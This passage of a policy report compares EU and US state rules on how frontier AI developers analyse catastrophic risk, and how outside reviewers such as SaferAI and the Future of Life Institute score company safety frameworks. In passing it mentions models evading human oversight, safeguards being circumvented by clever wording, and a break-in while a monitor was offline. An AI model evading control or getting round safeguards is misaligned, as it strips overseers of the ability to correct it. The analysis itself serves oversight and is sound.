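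| Stage | A thin version that a company might try | What a structured technique would add |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Confirm the four risks already on the list | Hazards the company considered and rejected, with reasons |
| Scenarios | A sentence or two for each risk | An explanation of how staff chose the scenarios |
| Risk modelling | One route to harm, described in prose | Every route the analyst considered, and how causes combine |
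| Estimation | The word "moderate" | Ratings or probabilities that a reader can trace and dispute |

The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, might reject the thin versions of the first three stages, but the thin version of the fourth is one of the Code's own examples of an estimate. A risk matrix is another example, but no stage requires a particular technique. A company that spent six months on a fault tree and one that held a single meeting could therefore submit the same one-word estimate.

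The main limit on this freedom is that signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk modelling. The Code defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as best, and the state of the art as going beyond that. A company therefore can't defend a weak method by pointing out that its competitors use it. But specialists haven't agreed on what the state of the art is for AI risks. Touzet and colleagues would probably include fault trees and event trees, which some supporters of STPA consider unsuitable for loss of control.

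When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A careful company would therefore have to consider the fictional misuse filter being offline, but it would not have to examine the filter, the release system and the dashboard one by one, as it would in an FMEA.

Root cause analysis comes closest to being a compulsory technique. A signatory must investigate each serious incident and send the AI Office a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed. An engineer could do this with a fault tree, which also works backwards from one event. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, but the root cause analysis can follow later.

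### Who has signed, and who sees the analysis

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the code of practice, and that Meta declined. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Anthropic. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, records that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta had still not signed in January 2026. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to show this in another way.

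The European Commission says its oversight of signatories will focus on monitoring whether they keep to the Code. In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories to help them apply it consistently. Full enforcement is due to start on 2 August. The experts who led the drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The unit's size matters because few other outsiders will see the full analyses.

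For each new model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report describing how it identified the risks, what its risk modelling found and how large it thinks each risk is. It may redact this report only where national security laws require it to. It must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

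A company could therefore have sent EU regulators an excellent fault tree without publishing anything that reaches even level 1 on the four-level scale. For companies that have signed, a lack of public evidence is now a weaker indication of what they do internally than it was in 2023.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thought the safety chapter might shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. American state legislators have so far asked for less analysis than the chapter does, though they have asked for more to be published.

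### Ten topics in three American states

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the main duty in California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. Three of them bear most directly on risk analysis:

- how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
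- how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The rest include safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the response to incidents.

The threshold topic is the closest to a rule about method, but it is based on the assumption that companies will look for danger by measuring capabilities. A company can fully describe its thresholds and tests without analyzing any way a capability could lead to a death. The standards topic could lead companies to structured techniques indirectly, since IEC 31010, the standard that Koessler and Schuett started from, lists many of them. But no particular standard is compulsory, and a company could probably satisfy the requirement with a paragraph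 about the standards it had consulted.

Legislators have also identified some hazards that companies could use as a starting list. All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

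New York's version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same ten topics, but companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Legislators added a finding that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information, and gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules and consider further publication requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares the two laws, which share much of their wording.

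Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes work.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted material and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company then has 30 days to publish the audit report, with redactions. If a framework promised an STPA before every release, an auditor could check that the analysis existed and compare it with what the company did. That could produce the first level 4 evidence from a legal requirement.

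The weakness is that the auditor checks compliance, and the company writes much of what it must comply with. If its framework says that experts meet to discuss the risks, the auditor can confirm that they met, but the law does not clearly require the auditor to check whether they overlooked the misuse filter.

| Rule | Timing | Freedom over method | Who can see the full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
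| EU Code of Practice | Full enforcement due from August 2026 | Some: scenarios and state-of-the-art risk modelling are compulsory | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Almost complete | No outsider by right |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Almost complete, but with a duty to give details | No outsider by right, unless new rules change this |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Almost complete | Independent auditor |

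In all three states, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send summaries of its risk assessments for internal use to a state agency, normally every three months. New York and Illinois exempt these internal-use summaries from public records requests.

### Why a legal duty can make frameworks vaguer

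SB 53 prohibits companies from materially misleading the public about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A framework that named FMEA today would therefore be better evidence that the company uses it than a blog post was in 2023, because the company would be taking a legal risk if it had never done the analysis.

The same rule discourages companies from naming specific techniques. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, gives the same maximums for Illinois. These are small sums for a frontier developer, but its lawyers would still prefer to avoid a violation. A company that promises an FMEA of every safeguard before release can easily be caught breaking the promise, while a failure to carry out a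 "holistic risk assessment" would be very hard to prove.

### What companies wrote to comply

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows the effect of the rules most clearly. Its threshold for severe harm closely follows the state laws' definition of a catastrophic risk. It covers the four risks on the EU's list and names the same steps for analysing them as the Code.

The rules therefore seem to have changed what OpenAI writes. This framework covers harmful manipulation and names stages of analysis, while the *Preparedness Framework* does neither. But the description is about as general as the Code, and OpenAI could have written it by restating each duty as something it does. Readers can still learn more from OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis of Codex, which none of these rules required.

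Anthropic also wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Its Risk Reports, which it promised in its own policy, are still the fullest public account of how it analyses risk. Both companies produced their most informative documents voluntarily.

### The case for leaving the method open

California lets developers choose their method of risk analysis as part of a "trust but verify" approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) outlined. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened the group that wrote the report after vetoing a stricter bill. SB 53 followed from the report, and a California State Assembly committee analysis called it a "very light-touch approach". Legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53.

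*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own methods and disclose the evidence behind them, and governments check what they say.

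Singer and colleagues treat the frameworks' level of detail as one of the design choices California has to make early, and they expect these choices to shape how the state manages risk for years. Their summary doesn't set a standard, but their argument implies that a framework must at least be detailed enough for somebody to verify. OpenAI's unnamed "structured processes" fall short of that, because an official would not know what to look for.

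The history of advice on risk assessment supports their caution, because the advice has changed faster than laws do. If legislators had copied the 2023 review into law, companies would have had to draw fishbone diagrams and could have ignored fault trees. Two years later, Campos and colleagues recommended fault trees as a central part of risk modelling.

Developers can also treat a compulsory technique as a formality. If the law had required an FMEA, the OpenAI team that underestimated its model in the summer of 2026 would probably have rated a break-in as unlikely, and the company's analysis would still have complied.

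### The case for prescribing it

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants federal rules under which developers' expertise would inform safety standards but developers would not set them alone. The concern is reasonable, because a company's choice of method determines which of its weaknesses will be found, even if the company does not intend this.

Letting companies choose how they analyze risk also makes them hard to compare. Readers can't tell, for example, whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the more careful threshold for automated AI research. If both had to show how faster research could lead to a catastrophe, their disagreement would at least be about something specific.

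The equipment around a frontier model should not be exempt from risk analysis just because specialists may not yet agree on how to analyse the model itself. Engineers have long had techniques for finding failures like OpenAI's missing monitor and the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

A rule could specify what companies must document without requiring a particular technique. Companies would have to name their method, list the hazards they considered and rejected, and describe what would happen if each safeguard failed to run. They could use an FMEA, an STPA or bow-tie diagrams, and withhold the parts that would help an attacker. New York's new office might be able to require some of this without another law, since it can write rules and companies there already have to describe their thresholds and safeguards "in detail".

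## What outside reviewers found

Several outside groups have graded the companies' safety frameworks and given low grades for risk analysis. Almost all the reviewers worked from public documents, so their scores measure how well a company describes its risk analysis, which may differ from how well it does the analysis.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The companies included G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and smaller developers such as Cohere. The criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues and fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment,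 and risk governance.

The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention a practice, and 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and a colleague scored governance. Two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

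Stelling and colleagues reviewed only the companies' frameworks. They excluded model reports and research papers, which SaferAI's 2024 edition had counted, partly because a paper may describe something a company did only once. This is a fair way to compare promises, but it leaves out the best public evidence of hazard analysis at these companies, including OpenAI's Codex paper and Google DeepMind's study of cyberattacks.

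Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 51%.

The risk identification scores are more relevant here than the totals. In the table, "Known risks" measures how well a company covers the risks in the research literature and explains what it leaves out. "Defined method" is one component of the risk modelling score.

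| Company | Risk identification | Known risks | Risk modelling | Defined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 18% | 41% | 50% |
| xAI | 22% | 25% | 31% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 38% | 29% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| G42 | 17% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 18% | 14% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 43% | 13% | 10% |
| Amazon | 11% | 13% | 11% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% | 9% | 0% |
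| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| Magic | 12% | 25% | 4% | 0% |
| Naver | 7% | 13% | 4% | 0% |

OpenAI leads on risk identification because it has a good list of risks, which earned 25 of the company's 32 points. Its risk modelling earned only seven.

The last column comes closest to measuring whether a company uses a structured technique. For full marks, a framework must commit to a precise method of exploring how harm could occur. Stelling and colleagues give event trees, fault trees and fishbone diagrams as examples. Eight of the 12 companies scored 0%.

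### Meta's score, worked through

Meta's 41% for risk modelling is the highest of the 12. It breaks down as follows:

| What the framework should contain | Meta's score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk models for every risk | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| A precisely defined method | 50% | 28% | 14 |
| A way to add red team findings to the risk models | 0% | 6% | 0 |
| Priority for the most severe and probable risks | 25% | 6% | 1.5 |
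| Outside experts who check the risk models | 25% | 20% | 5 |
| Total | | | 40.5 |

The same calculation gives xAI 20 points for publishing a risk model, 10 for outside checks and 0.6 for setting priorities. xAI, which had the second-highest score for risk modelling, therefore earned no points for having a method.

The method criterion also counts for only 2.8% of a company's overall rating, because it makes up 28% of risk modelling, which is 40% of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total. If xAI had published a complete procedure for drawing fault trees, its total would have risen by less than three points. Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% therefore don't measure how much either company uses techniques like FMEA.

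### Why companies did well or badly

Meta did best because it says in its framework that staff use threat modelling to develop scenarios for each catastrophic outcome and map the causal pathways that could lead to it. The framework also includes the scenarios. Meta lost marks for vagueness. Under a related criterion, on finding new risks after release, Stelling and colleagues note that Meta says the format of its workshops "may vary" and doesn't say how often it holds them.

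xAI published five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold detailed help. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry. In a bow tie, the five steps would be a chain on the left side, with the same barrier at each one. That looks like five layers of protection, but if one clever wording gets past the safeguard at every step, there is really only one layer.

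Cohere has the lowest total score but the highest score of any company (75%) for setting priorities among risks. Its framework rates the likelihood and severity of different harms as low, medium, high or very high. These ratings are the inputs to a risk matrix, one of the three techniques that Koessler and Schuett recommended most strongly. However, Cohere rates harms in general, without modelling how each one would happen, and it excludes some catastrophic risks as too speculative.

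NVIDIA scored 50% for setting priorities because it has a scoring formula. It scored 0% for method because the formula doesn't seem to be connected to any scenario.

Amazon scored 11% for risk modelling, although Stelling and colleagues found no description of risk modelling in its framework. Five of those points are for a promise to work with governments, experts and other companies on threat modelling, and another four come from partial credit for published risk models. Amazon already has a threshold for a model that gives a non-expert "material uplift" towards a weapon, and the reviewers suggest it could set out, step by step, how that help would lead to an attack.

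Naver, Microsoft and Magic score lowest on risk modelling. Naver doesn't mention it, Microsoft gives no indication of doing it, and Magic outlines no method. Yet Microsoft got 75% for naming the executives responsible for risks and for its rules on when to release a model, so a company can score well for how it approves a risk analysis without describing how it carries one out.

Stelling and colleagues looked for evidence that each capability threshold, together with the safeguards it triggers, would keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Without a risk model, a company cannot connect a test score to an amount of harm, so it is hard to see how any company could do better.

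### New risks and failing safeguards

In risk identification, companies scored lowest on finding risks that nobody has listed yet, and none got more than 10%. Amazon got 10% for saying that expert red teams can surface "early insights" into new capabilities.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a team effort to identify new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its list of categories was almost certainly incomplete. OpenAI dropped this from the 2025 version. Stelling and colleagues say the company would have scored higher if it had kept it.

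Their criterion, however, is narrower than it needs to be. It mainly rewards open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. This is a good way to discover surprising model behaviour, but it would probably not reveal that a release system switches to a filter that isn't running. A company that found such problems through STPA would have a strong process for identifying unknown hazards, and it is unclear how many points it would get.

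One criterion, on whether a company would notice that its safeguards had stopped working well enough, does mention "failure mode analysis". Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 50% on it, the highest score in the full results table. Stelling and colleagues give other reasons for these scores, such as Anthropic's promise to say in advance what evidence would show that a system is operating within the accepted range. They don't report that any company commits to a failure mode analysis.

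OpenAI's score of 50% is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while no monitor was running. The score may still be correct, because Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a process and say they can't tell whether the process is any good. But a reader who took the score as reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring would have been misled.

Frameworks can also lose detail. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 said the company would update its safety cases through red teaming and revisions to its threat models. Version 3.0 says the company may update them if monitoring after release makes that necessary, which no longer commits it to revisiting its threat models. Stelling and colleagues point out that the change might affect only what Google DeepMind tells the public. Outsiders can't tell whether that is the case, because the company published no explanation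 with the change.

### How far to trust the scores

Small differences between companies' scores mean nothing, because the study's tables differ by a few points in places. Anthropic's total is 34% in one table and 35% in another, and the tables also differ on whether OpenAI or Meta leads on risk analysis. Google DeepMind's score on the failure mode criterion is 50% in the results table and 75% in the text. The summary for NVIDIA lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" among its strengths and "lacking risk modeling" among its weaknesses.

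At least one finding is also questionable. Stelling and colleagues write that no company sets a measurable limit on how often its safeguards may fail. But xAI's framework of August 2025, the version they scored, aims for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. They may have had a reason for not counting this, but it looks like the kind of limit they wanted.

The choice of criteria matters even more. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published risk identification scores under an earlier set of criteria. Meta got 69% for risk modelling and xAI got 1%, a gap of 68 points, compared with ten points in the SaferAI study. xAI replaced a draft framework with a final one in August 2025, which probably explains much of its rise. Meta's basic approach stayed the same until April 2026, so its score more likely fell because the criteria became stricter than because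 its practice got worse.

The totals have been steadier. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which also used 65 criteria. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024, but that edition gave credit for model reports and research papers, so their decline may partly reflect the change in what SaferAI counted.

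Some of the study's scores are also out of date. The outdated scores are for version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, and a Meta framework that didn't cover loss of control. The scores for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and xAI's framework still apply to the documents those companies were using in mid-2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

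SaferAI, too, has an interest in the results. Three of the study's six authors (Murray, Campos and Papadatos) helped write the proposal that supplies the criteria, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could score badly. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. The study discloses this, and G42's 0% for method suggests that the scorers didn't favor it.

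Different weights could move Meta above OpenAI, or even xAI above Anthropic, but the eight zeros for method would still provide no evidence that those frameworks describe a structured technique.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on a much wider range of conduct. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including military contracts, watermarks and protection for whistleblowers. Seven reviewers, mostly professors of machine learning and specialists in AI governance, gave letter grades for the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

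Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Two of the six areas sound as though they would show whether a company analyses hazards:

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
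| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

"Risk Assessment" is a misleading name for the second column. The institute says that this area covers how companies identify and assess risks, but all six of its indicators concern testing:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- how hard the testers tried to bring those capabilities out
- trials of whether a model helps people do harm
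- independent review of the company's safety tests
- outside testing before release
- payments to people who report weaknesses

A company could get an A on these criteria without ever having written down a hazard, and it would get no credit for an excellent STPA of its release process. One reviewer noticed this and complained that there was "no discussion of how risks are chosen".

OpenAI's case shows that the grade is a poor measure of hazards. The institute named OpenAI the leader in this area for its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. It used evidence up to 3 June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may well have deserved its grade for testing, but the break-in involved a failure in the arrangements around a test.

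The review did come close to the problem in another way. In answer to a question, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use before it begins. An STPA looks for such problems with the order of events and with information missing when a decision is made, but the reviewers could raise this one without an STPA because OpenAI had told them about the timing.

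### What the index says about risk identification

Risk identification is one of four indicators under "Safety Frameworks". The reviewers gave one grade for the whole area and could weight the indicators as they liked, so Anthropic's B- may reflect its governance more than its analysis. The institute's notes for the reviewers, which summarise each framework as it stood in spring 2026, are more informative than the grade.

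On risk modelling, the notes record that OpenAI requires a threat model for each category of risk it tracks but "does not mention the specific methodologies involved". They record no specific method for Google DeepMind either. xAI has threat modelling for biological and chemical weapons but mentions none for other risks.

Meta's entry is the fullest. One reviewer praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", but the panel found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

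Anthropic's entry draws partly on its Frontier Compliance Framework, which lists these ways to identify risks: literature reviews, expert consultation, the company's own research, monitoring of released models and incident investigations. The list does not describe how staff turn the findings into a complete set of hazards. The framework also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which Anthropic's best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, leaves out.

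In 2023, Koessler and Schuett found no public information about company taxonomies of catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's current framework says that its staff draw on "internal risk taxonomies", which is level 1 evidence that the company now uses them. Outsiders can't tell what the taxonomies contain, and taxonomies aren't one of the five techniques, but companies rarely name a method in their own policies.

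DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published frameworks. The institute credits the three Chinese companies with signing general commitments, and Mistral with signing the pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It also describes a voluntary Chinese standard under which an organisation's ability to identify risks includes "selecting appropriate tools, techniques, and methods". This wording is more direct than anything in the three American state laws, but the notes contain no evidence that any of these companies has acted on it.

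Two reviewers can judge the same sentence in a framework quite differently. Under "unknown risks", the institute credits OpenAI with red teaming, adversarial testing and payments for reported bugs. Stelling and colleagues read the same version of the document and gave OpenAI 0%. Their reading seems better, because the institute says in its summary that these measures look for weaknesses across OpenAI's corporate, research and product systems, which isn't the same as discovering new ways for a model to cause a catastrophe.

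### What other reviewers say about method

Two 2025 reviews that did not use scores reached much the same conclusion. Mylius found no systematic method for identifying hazards, and Touzet and colleagues found mostly capability measurements. The Future of Life Institute's previous report, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), listed transparent threat modelling among the basic requirements that companies still failed to meet.

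Ziosi and colleagues, writing at Oxford in February 2026, compared risk management in frontier AI with risk management more generally, from planning to mitigation. They concluded that the safety practices emerging at AI companies are "often misaligned with, or may undermine, established risk management frameworks". They attribute this partly to the standards available. Most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and were meant for narrow-purpose systems, and scientists haven't settled on replacements, so a company would have trouble finding an established standard it could follow exactly.

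### What the reviewers could not see

The five reviews overlap heavily in sources and people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, which also gave it the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. Most of the people who wrote the paper by Touzet and colleagues work at SaferAI. One of the institute's seven reviewers, Robert Trager, directs the Oxford initiative that published the paper by Ziosi and colleagues. The institute's reviewers did set their own grades, and Mylius appears to have worked separately. Still, if SaferAI had overlooked a passage in a framework, the mistake could easily have spread to other reviews.

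The larger limit is access, since none of these reviews reports that anyone inspected a company's internal hazard tables, diagrams or minutes. The institute says in its 2026 report that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Stelling and colleagues say the same about their scores, but argue that low scores are still informative because a framework that omits a practice, taken at face value, "likely describes inadequate risk management". That is true of the framework, but it leaves open whether the company's safety team has a detailed analysis of failure modes that it hasn't published.

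Scores can also overstate what a company does, because it may promise an analysis to improve its score and never do it. xAI committed to publishing test results, then released Grok 4 without a model report. Stelling and colleagues found that on 24 of their 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers had a top score. They suggest that smaller companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

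The institute gave all nine companies some opportunity to fill the gaps by sending them a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier years. The entries on risk modelling cite pages of the frameworks but no survey answers, so the replies added nothing to the public record on this subject. Stelling and colleagues do not describe any step at which companies could correct their draft scores.

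Outside audits would be a better source, because auditors can ask to see the worksheets. G42 promises a yearly audit of whether it has followed its framework. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised a review about once a year of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that staff had written a threat model without checking whether it missed anything. Anthropic did expect independent experts to check its threat modelling for one purpose, protecting its models from theft.

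Stelling and colleagues checked whether each of 12 companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings independently. All 12 scored 0%, so an auditor who saw more might still be unable to report it.
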